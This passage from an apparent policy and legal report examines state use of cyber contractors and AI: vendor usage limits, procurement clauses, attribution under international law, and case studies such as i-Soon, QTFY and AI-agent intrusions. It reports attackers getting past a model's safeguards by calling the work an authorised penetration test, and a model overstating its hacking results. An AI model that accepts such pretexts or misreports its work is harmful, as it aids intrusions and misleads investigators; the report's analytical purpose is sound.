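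Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It opened a second review after the August article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's cloud and AI subscriptions.

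Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from the company's own records, such as accounts and internal messages. He thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Microsoft could switch the service off at any time, but it learned of a reason to do so only from journalists.

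Suspension also came too late to have much effect on the archive. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its own terms against a government, which few suppliers have done, and that may make other customers more careful. But a state with money and a few weeks' notice can usually find another host.

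Other suppliers could copy Microsoft's check. Nobody can tell what is in a phone call from storage volumes, locations and billing records, but these records were enough to support part of the newspaper's story. A supplier could review them for its riskiest government customers without waiting for a press report. This wouldn't work on a classified network, where an integrator or the government would hold most of the records.

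### The proposed procurement clause

While Anthropic was fighting over one set of contracts, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to settle the question for civilian purchases. It published a draft clause on AI on 6 March 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a contractor would have to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful" purpose, and the system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The draft would therefore have covered the system's refusals as well as the supplier's written usage rules.

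The draft also made contractors responsible for their AI providers' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to certify that its AI provider complied with every term, although it had bought access by clicking "accept" on an agreement it couldn't negotiate. Flow-down clauses normally pass duties from the supplier towards the user, but this one would have passed the government's demands up the chain to a provider that never signed the contract. An integrator in that position would probably choose a provider without restrictions.

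Industry objected to the March draft, and on 17 June GSA published a new version. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) attributes the change partly to complaints about the unlimited licence and the ban on foreign components. According to PilieroMazza (2026), the clause now applies only where a large language model will process government data, but the duties it places on contractors are more detailed and easier to enforce. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions, such as requiring the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. GSA took comments until 3 August, and the clause is still a proposal. Hegseth's January order already requires an "any lawful use" term in military contracts.

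### When the buyer is supposed to supervise

An "any lawful use" term leaves the government to supervise itself and its contractors. Military contracting has long assumed that the government will do this. A contracting officer signs the agreement, and on-site representatives are supposed to check the work.

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine how well contracting had worked in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that the United States had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud. Agencies had come to depend on contractors without employing enough trained officials to manage them. Military units often assigned contract oversight to someone who already had another job and might go home before learning how to do this one. The officer with "zero visibility" into the Afghan trucking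 subcontractors worked in this system.

The record of contractors in these wars is a warning for AI, though the comparison isn't exact. Nobody could reconstruct everything a convoy guard did on a road in Kandahar, but a government that runs a model on its own network can keep every prompt and answer. Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, so an inspector with the right clearance could start with the highest scores. The buyer could therefore supervise AI work better than it ever supervised trucking, if it hires people to read the records and gives them some independence from the users.

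That assumes a government that wants to know. The state client of a deniable contractor may prefer that nobody keep the logs at all.

### Should a vendor be able to limit lawful use?

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer for military operations and Anthropic's board is unelected. Michael said the company's leaders told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Ukraine had a similar problem in 2022, when Elon Musk refused its request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a strike on the Russian fleet.

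Restrictions can also multiply. At the May 2026 appeal hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If five suppliers each wrote their own rules, an army would have to keep track of which model could help with which lawful task. Even a Lawfare analysis that considered the designation illegal acknowledged that Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability.

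A supplier knows things about its product that the buyer may not. Amodei told the department that his proposed limits came from how the models behave and where they fail, and he thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This resembles a manufacturer refusing to certify an engine above a certain load, which is not a claim to command the aircraft. But he objected to mass surveillance because he feared Claude would do it too well. He argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a programme could be lawful mainly because legislators had not thought of it.

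A supplier that accepts the word "lawful" also agrees to rely on the customer's judgement. The government's own lawyers usually decide what the word covers, sometimes in secret, and a court may not consider the matter for years, if ever.

It seems reasonable to let a vendor set limits before a sale and much less reasonable to let it intervene during an operation. A buyer that knows the limits in advance can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to switch. It is harder to decide whether the government may also punish the vendor for its terms. If the September ruling stands, a company that insists on a restriction risks exclusion from a market much larger than the contract in dispute, and most companies will probably give in.

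Even a vendor that refuses to relax its restrictions can do little alone. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so Anthropic's restrictions now apply to almost nobody there. A restriction protects people outside the company's customer base only if the other leading providers adopt it or a legislature makes it law.

### The controls applied to the worked case

The provider in State D had every control that Anthropic lacked on the Pentagon's systems, but it failed to use them when its monitoring flagged the account. Inattention of this kind is easier to fix than a lack of access.

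The result would have been worse if the ministry had bought the model itself, through an integrator, and let the contractor use it on the ministry's closed network. There would have been no warning in the second month, and when a journalist in State E complained, the provider would have had no logs to search and no account to suspend. The model would still have refused some requests, but the contractor's staff could have looked for prompts that got around the refusals.

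An "any lawful use" term would have removed the usage rules as well. Reading exiled critics' mail may be legal under State A's law, though it is presumably a crime in State E. If State A copied the Pentagon's wording, the permission would extend to its contractors and subcontractors, so the thirty people in State B could claim it too. A more careful provider would require that any use also be lawful where the targets live, and that the ministry keep the logs and show them to an independent inspector. The ministry might well refuse, and the provider would then learn something about its customer while it could still decline the sale.

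## When a contractor's act counts as the act of a state

If the journalists in the worked case persuade State E to take up their complaint, State E will have to show that the break-ins are attributable to State A and that they breach a duty State A owes under international law. The rules on attribution come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances in which international courts and similar bodies had referred to them by January 2010.

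Governments and lawyers have largely carried these rules over to cyber operations. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written by a group of European and Chinese experts and published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, uses these rules as its starting point. CCDCOE's *State responsibility*, part of an online guide to cyber law, quotes the African Union's 2024 position, which accepts the customary rules "subject to the emergence of specific rules of attribution". No specific rule for AI has emerged.

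### Officials, licensed firms and hired hands

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Ministries, courts and local councils all count as state organs. In 1999 Arizona executed a German citizen despite an order from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, and the United States was responsible for it.

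Under Article 5, a state is also responsible for private firms that its law empowers to exercise public authority. If a company's guards run a prison, the state is responsible for how they detain and discipline people. If a railway company has police powers, the state is responsible when the company uses them, but not when it sells tickets. The Commission calls this category narrow because the law must specifically grant public authority, not merely permit an activity.

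A state can't avoid responsibility by showing that its officials broke the rules. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers who had failed to extort money from a French citizen took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank. Article 7 applies the same rule to all state organs and to firms covered by Article 5, provided they act in an official capacity. A tribunal found that Iran was not responsible for an airline agent who demanded extra money for a seat on a flight, because he had acted privately.

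Most contractors are neither organs nor holders of public authority, so they come under Article 8. A private person's conduct is attributable to a state if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the unlawful conduct. Article 7 does not apply to such contractors. When a state gives a private firm lawful instructions, it does not normally take on the risk that the firm will carry them out unlawfully. A court has to decide whether the unlawful act was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it.

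Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts afterwards. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to continue it. A state does not adopt conduct merely by approving of it or benefiting from it. After unknown men kidnapped a war crimes suspect in Yugoslavia and delivered him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia, a UN tribunal held that the force had not adopted the kidnapping by taking him into custody. President Putin's admission that Russia had paid for Wagner probably does not amount to adoption either.

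Article 16 concerns a state that helps another state to break the law. The helper must know the circumstances, intend to facilitate the wrong, and be bound by the same obligation. Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility for the American bombing of Tripoli in 1986, because some of the aircraft had flown from British bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, which would mean there was no wrong to assist. Such claims are also hard to bring to court, because the ICJ won't judge the helper if it must first judge a state that is not a party to the case and has not consented to its jurisdiction.

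Article 16 does not cover help to private groups, but a state that arms rebels or pays contractors may still break other rules. The main cases about control concern governments that gave such help.

### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped to select their targets. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's argument that this support made everything the contras did attributable to the United States. It held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them.

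The United States was responsible for its own support of the contras. It was also responsible for the mines that people in its pay laid in Nicaraguan harbours under the supervision of American agents. Both the minelayers and the contras received American money, so payment alone did not determine whether their acts counted as acts of the United States.

The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a different view in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. The tribunal saw no reason to require such strict control in every case. A state that hires one person for one act might have to give specific instructions for the act to count as its own, but "overall control" was enough for an organised group, which carries out a series of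 activities under a command structure. The state had to go beyond financing and equipping the group and help plan and supervise its military operations. The judges reasoned that states could otherwise avoid responsibility by pointing to the lack of specific instructions.

The ICJ rejected this reasoning in 2007, when Bosnia sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It said the tribunal tried individuals and did not need to settle when states are responsible. The Court accepted that a looser test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but said that for state responsibility it "stretches too far, almost to breaking point". Bosnia had also argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so the Court should look at Serbia's control over the whole campaign. The Court instead required instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred.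 It held that the killings were not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

A state can break international law by supporting a group even if it isn't responsible for the group's acts. The ICJ (2005) found no credible evidence that Uganda had created and controlled the MLC, a rebel movement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Uganda had broken the law by giving irregular forces military, logistic, economic and financial support, as New Vision's *ICJ Judgement on Uganda-DRC case* (2005) reports. Uganda was also responsible for failing to prevent abuses by others in the district of Ituri, which its army occupied, including abuses by rebels it did not control.

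Outside Ituri, Congo could not recover compensation from Uganda for damage by rebels whom Uganda did not control, but it could recover where Uganda's unlawful support for the MLC had caused the injury, according to *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. In February 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million of the $13.4 billion Congo had claimed, according to CounterVortex's *ICJ: Uganda must pay conflict reparations to DRC*.

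The strict test remains the ICJ's rule, and the Court has a respectable reason for it. Many governments fund foreign armies, police forces and companies, and few would accept responsibility for every crime the recipients commit. But the test was easier to defend for rebel movements like the contras, who had their own reasons to fight Nicaragua's government. A firm that reads journalists' mail for a fee would probably not have targeted those journalists if nobody had hired it.

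### Why a vague client is safer

The strict test gives a government a reason to tell its contractor as little as possible. The ministry in State A could have obtained the same mail in several ways.

| How the ministry gets the mail | What State E must show for attribution | If the hackers go further than the ministry wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own officers steal it | They acted in an official capacity | State A still answers |
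| A private firm steals it using interception powers granted by State A's law | The firm was using those powers | State A still answers |
| It tells a contractor to break into twelve accounts | The instruction | State A answers if the extra acts were incidental to the job |
| It asks a contractor to find the journalists' sources | The request amounted to an instruction to break in, or the ministry directed or controlled the break-ins | State A probably doesn't answer |

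A ministry takes on the most responsibility when it openly grants a contractor powers, and the least when it pays for a result without discussing methods. Perversely, supervising the contractor also adds to the ministry's responsibility. The Montreux Document, described earlier, advises governments to vet and monitor the security companies they hire. A ministry that approved each target and inspected the contractor's logs would be following the spirit of that advice, but it would also be supplying evidence of its own control, making it easier to hold responsible than a ministry that never asked questions.

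Vagueness is risky for the client. A contractor that has to guess what the ministry wants may steal the wrong mail or cause a scandal, and a ministry that cares about the result will be tempted to send corrections. Those corrections may be the instructions State E needs. Vagueness therefore benefits the client most when the contractor can work well without further guidance, and AI agents may make that easier.

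### Contractors whose agents choose the targets

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, deciding what to do next and using tools such as a browser or a mail program. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People still chose the targets, but a contractor could leave that choice to the agents as well.

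The law should treat an AI agent as an instrument of whoever sets its task and runs it. Article 8 covers the conduct of "a person or group of persons", and software is neither. If State A's security service runs the agent, Article 4 applies, even if nobody expected the agent to target a particular journalist. A state is already responsible for the acts of an officer who disobeys orders, so it would be strange to excuse it because a program did something unexpected. If a person or agency decided to switch on a fully autonomous weapon, it seems unnecessary to go further and treat the weapon much like an organ of the state that uses it, as some lawyers would.

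The agent's freedom matters more in the relationship between the state and the contractor. The contractor can't disown what its agents do, because it runs them, but the ministry can say that it never knew whom the agents would choose. Whether a state buys a service or a system therefore makes a legal difference. If Mali's intelligence service operates the interception platform that a consultant built for it, as described earlier, its interceptions are Mali's own acts. If the service had instead paid a firm for weekly reports and left the platform with the firm, a claimant would have to satisfy Article 8.

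In deciding whether a state instructed its contractor to hack, the state's silence about methods should matter more than its failure to name targets. Suppose that State A asks its contractor to identify everyone who leaks to the exiled press, and the contractor's agents pick 200 people. The lack of names should not matter much, because a man who tells a gunman to kill every witness has given an instruction even if he can't name the witnesses. The harder issue is that State A has not said how to identify the leakers, and the contractor might do so by reading published articles and social media. If State A asked for private messages, or knew that the contractor would get them by hacking, the request looks much more like an instruction to break into the leakers' accounts.

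Effective control would be harder to prove. Agents may try thousands of passwords and accounts in a week, with no official involved in any particular attempt. A court could treat the whole campaign as one operation, but Bosnia's similar argument about genocide failed in 2007. Germany's 2021 position on cyber operations gives limited support to a finding of control. Under that position, a state can control an operation without knowing or influencing every detail, especially the technical ones. On that view, a ministry that approved the targets could not escape responsibility just because an agent wrote the messages.

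Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons rather than other military uses of AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that the core legal issues are the same as for other cyber operations, though autonomy makes them more complex and increases the risk of violations. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* takes nearly the opposite view, that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent.

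The Australian view fits the Articles better. Article 4 does not require State E to prove what an official intended. Intent matters for aid under Article 16, and an assisting state could plausibly say that it did not intend what another state's agents later did.

International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) puts more weight on causation and foreseeability. Under this approach, a court would ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. This test would cover the ministry that gave vague instructions, since it could easily foresee what its contractor would do. But the Commission's commentary expressly distinguishes attribution from factual causation. Foreseeability can help show what a state's own support caused, as in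 the Congo case, but under present law it can't replace instructions or control as a basis for attribution.

### The fallback of due diligence

If the contractor's acts are not attributable to its client, State E can seek redress from the states where the companies operate. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ (1949) could not establish who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It relied partly on the principle that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

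The word "knowingly" limits this duty considerably. The Court held that a government's control of a territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there. Albania had lookouts on the coast, but a government normally does not see what customers ask an AI model on a server in its territory.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the duty to cyber operations only if they affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. A state that knows or should know of such an operation must take all feasible measures to stop it. Most of the Manual's experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations, so governments would not have to monitor their networks.

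State B is the most obvious candidate in the worked case, since the contractor's staff work there and its police could visit the office. The case against State C is weaker, because the reseller supplied access under an ordinary contract and may not have handled the stolen mail. If the model runs on servers in State D, the contractor used that state's territory more directly. But the provider's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. The provider flagged the account in the second month, and nothing suggests that it told anyone in State D's government.

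A law requiring providers to report serious misuse would change this. The reports would help the government stop an operation, but they would also give it the knowledge that triggers the duty, so some governments might prefer not to receive them. Treating a state as knowing what it should have known reduces the advantage of ignorance, but only if the state had some reason to look. If the contractor had run an open-weight model on its own computers, neither State C nor State D would have had anything to stop.

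Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts set out a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. Britain argued in 2021 that the non-binding wording shows there is too little state practice to establish a specific rule of customary law. Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among the states that accept a binding duty.

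The supporters have the better argument about principle. The ICJ derived the duty from general principles, and nothing in its reasoning limits the duty to the sea. But customary law depends on what states do and accept, so objections from states with large cyber capabilities carry some weight. Those states may fear being blamed by other governments for every criminal who rents a server in their territory, though the Manual's limits address much of that concern. State E should notify State B in any case. After a notice that names the company and the stolen accounts, State B could no longer plausibly claim not to know, whether or not it accepts a legal duty to act.

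### Lowering the threshold

Some scholars want to make it easier to hold the client state responsible. Scott Shackelford, for example, argued in 2010 for applying the overall control test to cyber attacks. This would make a difference where a ministry helps plan a campaign but leaves each break-in to the contractor. It would make less difference in the worked case, where the ministry supplied names and money but took no part in planning or supervision. Since the tribunal developed the test for organised military groups, State E would also have to persuade a court that a firm of thirty people is comparable.

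In 2013, Peter Margulies proposed a "virtual control" test, under which a state that had funded or equipped the people behind an attack would have to show that it was not responsible. This fits deniable contractors better, because the client holds the contract, messages and payment records that the victim can't get. The ICJ shifted the burden of proof in a similar way in its 2022 judgment on compensation, though not for attribution. Uganda had to show that particular injuries in occupied Ituri had not resulted from its failure to prevent abuses.

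Funding alone seems too weak a basis for presuming that a government instructed a contractor. A health ministry that hires a consultancy should not have to prove that it had no role in an unrelated hack by the same firm. A narrower rule could presume that a government gave instructions if it named the targets, received material that obviously came from a break-in, and kept paying. The government could rebut the presumption by producing its records or by showing that it had stopped the work and reported the firm. An honest government could usually do one of these.

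Any lower threshold would justify more retaliation, sometimes against the wrong government. International law allows an injured state to take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, against the state responsible. A rival could hire a contractor through a front company and leave a trail leading to someone else. A presumption would therefore be safer as a rule for courts than as a licence for governments to retaliate on their own judgement.

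*Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones (2026)* recommends examining a system's whole life cycle, from design through deployment to use. This could strengthen both attribution and responsibility for omissions. A court could look beyond the final break-in and ask, for example, who gave the agents access to hacking tools and who chose not to limit their targets. This approach suits a state that develops or commissions its own system. In a chain of ordinary commercial companies, though, a provider that doesn't know the ministry is involved makes most of the early decisions.

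None of these proposals is established law, and governments that hire contractors have little reason to support them. Willing states could adopt the narrow presumption among themselves by treaty, much as the early UN drafts would have barred their parties from outsourcing any intelligence collection. But the governments most likely to use deniable contractors could decline to join.

### The rules applied to the worked case

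| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| State organs (Article 4) | The contractor is not an organ of State A. A firm can count as one if it depends completely on the state, but half of this firm's income comes from corporate clients. The ministry's requests, its reading of the messages and the arrests are all acts of State A. |
| Public authority (Article 5) | Nothing suggests that State A's law gave the contractor powers to intercept mail. |
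| Acts beyond instructions (Article 7) | This does not cover the contractor. If the official who supplied the names exceeded his authority, State A still answers for what he did. |
| Instruction, direction or control (Article 8) | Instruction is arguable. Effective control is unlikely, because the ministry did not choose the methods or supervise the work. |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | Probably not. State A used the stolen mail but never accepted the break-ins as its own. |
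| Aid to another state (Article 16) | Nothing suggests that the governments of States B, C or D knew of the operation or intended to help. |
| Due diligence | State B should act once it knows, if the duty binds it and the harm is serious enough. The claims against States C and D are weaker. |

State E's best argument under Article 8 depends on timing. When the official handed over twelve names and asked for their sources, he might have expected lawful research. After the first extracts from private messages arrived, the ministry could hardly have still believed the research was lawful. It kept paying and received more extracts every week. A court could treat the ongoing request as an instruction to continue the break-ins, which would make State A responsible for the later ones even if the first was the contractor's own idea. A stricter court would hold that accepting stolen messages is not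 the same as ordering their theft. A request from the ministry for more from a particular account would probably be enough to show an instruction, at least for that account.

If the contractor's agents had added one journalist's sister to the list, the state's responsibility for that break-in would depend on whether it was incidental to the search for sources. It probably was if she passed messages for him, but probably not if the agents emptied her bank account.

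Even if State E establishes attribution, it still has to identify a breach. International law does not generally forbid peacetime spying, and the Tallinn Manual takes the view that cyber espionage is unlawful only if the method breaks some other rule. States also disagree about whether a remote intrusion that damages nothing violates sovereignty. The same difficulty affects due diligence, because State B has to stop only acts contrary to State E's rights. The journalists may also still be citizens of State A, which would make it harder for State E to bring a claim on their behalf.

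The two people whom State A arrested may have a simpler claim. Police made the arrests and officials read the messages that named them, so Article 4 covers both acts regardless of the contractor's status. If State A has joined a human rights treaty that protects privacy and liberty, and the two were in its territory, they could challenge its officials' conduct. They would not need to prove that the ministry ordered any break-in, but they would need evidence that the stolen mail led to their arrest.

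## Proving who was behind an operation

The journalists in State E know only that someone read their mail. To build a claim against State A, an investigator would want to know which tool the intruders used, which people operated it, which firm employed them and which state the firm was serving. Public accusations often merge these questions, although evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

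| Finding | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Traces on the victim's systems, an AI provider's logs | Many groups may have the same tool |
| Operator | Account details, internet addresses, repeated mistakes | A hijacked computer can point to a bystander |
| Firm | Company registrations, staff lists, internal messages | The firm may have sold access to somebody else |
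| State | Contracts, payments, instructions, officials' use of the results | A firm may steal first and look for a buyer afterwards |

The findings can come in a different order. A leaked contract, for example, can connect a firm to a ministry before anyone has identified the operator. But when one finding rests on another, the uncertainty accumulates. Suppose an investigator is 90 per cent sure of the operator, 90 per cent sure that this operator worked for a particular firm, and 90 per cent sure that the firm was working for a particular state. The chance that all three findings are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

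### How sure a court or a government has to be

The ICJ requires the strongest proof for the gravest charges. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence, both for the acts and for their attribution to the state. It has not set a standard for hacking. Breaking into nine mail accounts is far less grave than genocide, so State E could probably succeed with weaker evidence, but it is hard to say how much weaker.

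A 2003 judgment suggests the Court would still be strict about proof. The United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf in 1988. Other mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines, including some from an Iranian ship that American forces had captured. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

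A victim state can sometimes rely on indirect evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court let Britain do so because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would have been, though the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. State E could make a similar argument about the ministry's files.

American intelligence analysts state how likely a conclusion is ("likely" means roughly 55 to 80 per cent) separately from their confidence in the sources and reasoning behind it. Agencies with access to much the same material can disagree. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. Even a high-confidence judgment can be wrong, but a government may still expel diplomats or impose sanctions based on one. Several governments, including the British and American,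 deny that international law obliges them to publish their evidence.

In the United States, a grand jury can bring charges and a judge can approve the seizure of a website on probable cause, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Cases against contract hackers often stop at that stage because the accused live in a country that won't extradite them.

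### i-Soon's price list

In February 2024 an unknown person published internal files from i-Soon, a hacking company founded in Shanghai. The files included contracts, staff chats and sales material, and gave outsiders a rare look inside the hacking trade.

The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, made public in March 2025, alleges that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security. It also alleges that i-Soon charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. At those prices, the nine accounts in the worked case would cost between $90,000 and $675,000. An unusually large payment for "media risk monitoring" could be a useful clue, though innocent consultancies sometimes overcharge too.

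The indictment describes several relationships between the company and the state, which matter for legal attribution.

- **Hacking to order.** A police officer in Chengdu allegedly directed an attack that shut down the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party. He later gave i-Soon the username and password of the site's administrator.
- **Hacking on speculation.** In 2022 i-Soon's staff broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly and then offered the contents to several branches of the Ministry of State Security.
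- **Selling tools.** Police in Shanghai worked with i-Soon's staff to break into the email of a religious leader's employee, using the company's software.

An order from an officer is good evidence of an instruction, and anything the Shanghai police did themselves is an act of the state. Theft that the firm carried out on speculation is harder to attribute to the state, even though the same firm and the same ministry, as a customer, were involved. In another case, the company allegedly offered access to a religious organisation's inboxes, and at least one agency responded with further directions. The state's legal responsibility may have changed when the agency responded, so investigators need dated messages as well as a client list.

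i-Soon called its hacking "penetration testing", the same excuse that the contractor in the worked case gave its reseller. It was less careful elsewhere. Domains that it used for hacking were registered in its chief executive's own name.

According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the defendants are eight employees and two police officers, and the FBI wants to arrest all ten. Naming the officers makes this case stronger than most because it connects particular officials to particular targets, but no trial has tested the allegations.

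### Seven years on the trail of QTFY

QTFY was a group of hackers employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private Chinese company. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains behind the group's two platforms. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and attacked it, while QTRouter disguised where attacks came from. The targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

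The Canadian news site The Bureau describes how the FBI made the connection. In August 2019 somebody twice tried to break into a NASA server. The internet address behind the attempts led to an account in the name of a man in Changsha, and that account was linked to two Gmail addresses. The FBI served its first search warrant on Google 15 months later. It found five connected accounts, and their shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that the same person was using some of them. The accounts contained years of complaints from organisations the hackers had attacked. One of the group's accounts had used PayPal and a Chinese bank's debit card to pay $85.70 to register a domain that the platforms relied on.

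That evidence mostly concerned the operators and their firm. To link them to the state, the FBI relied on payments from the Ministry of State Security to the firm. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that former soldiers in the group used their contacts to win contracts. It also lists the firm's business relationships, including one with a security ministry unit in Guangxi that had also hired i-Soon.

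*US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's customers also included the army and unspecified clients outside the Chinese government. The company used the platforms itself and sold access to others, so traffic from QTRouter could not by itself show whether an attack came from the company, a ministry or another customer. The US agencies found technical signs that government staff in four parts of China had used QTRouter. This is strong evidence that the state used it, but proving that the ministry ordered the June 2021 scan of an American children's hospital would take more than evidence that the ministry paid the company.

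The investigation also took a long time. QTFY was still scanning an American election system in June 2026, nearly seven years after the attempts on NASA. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) notes that another network of hijacked devices, which the US government also traced to a Chinese technology company, ran for more than four years before the authorities disrupted it. A contractor on a five-month job may finish before anyone has enough evidence to name it.

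### The AI provider as a witness

AI can make it easier to prove who was behind an operation. A victim's computer mostly contains traces of what an intruder did, but an AI provider may also have the intruder's instructions, including the targets and the cover story. A careless contractor might also use the model to write reports for its client, which could help investigators identify the client.

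The best-known example is the September 2025 spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. People stepped in at only about four to six important points in each campaign. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the extent of the operation. It banned the accounts, notified victims and attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

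The attribution drew criticism because outsiders had little way to check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. SC Media noted that the security community usually looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and government statements before accepting such claims.

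Beaumont's criticism is more serious than LeCun's, which concerns Anthropic's motives. A company with a commercial interest can still report accurately what happened on its own servers. Anthropic was in a good position to know what the accounts asked Claude to do, but its logs alone would not normally show who employed the people behind them, and the report didn't give the evidence linking the accounts to the Chinese state. "High confidence" is also hard to interpret when a company uses it without explaining its scale.

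Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. A log entry that describes a successful break-in therefore doesn't prove that the break-in happened, and an investigator should compare it with the victim's records.

### The attack on Taiwan's agencies

In early July 2026, somebody attacked Taiwan's government for four days using up to eight AI agents at a time. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises an analysis of the attack by Dream, an Israeli security company. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorised penetration test.

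Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source. Dream could reconstruct much of the operation but could not establish which model the agents had used. If the attackers used a hosted model, its provider may still have a record of their requests, but the investigators did not know which provider to ask. No provider would have a record if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

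Investigators can sometimes tell which open model an attacker used. Lee reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found state-affiliated Chinese groups using DeepSeek and other open-source models, and that these groups had more than doubled their attacks. But knowing that an attacker used DeepSeek does little to identify them, because anyone can download its models. Lee also points out that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products. When an attacker uses such a company's hosted service, the company may therefore have evidence that it doesn't share.

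### ARTEX, a tool that anyone can use

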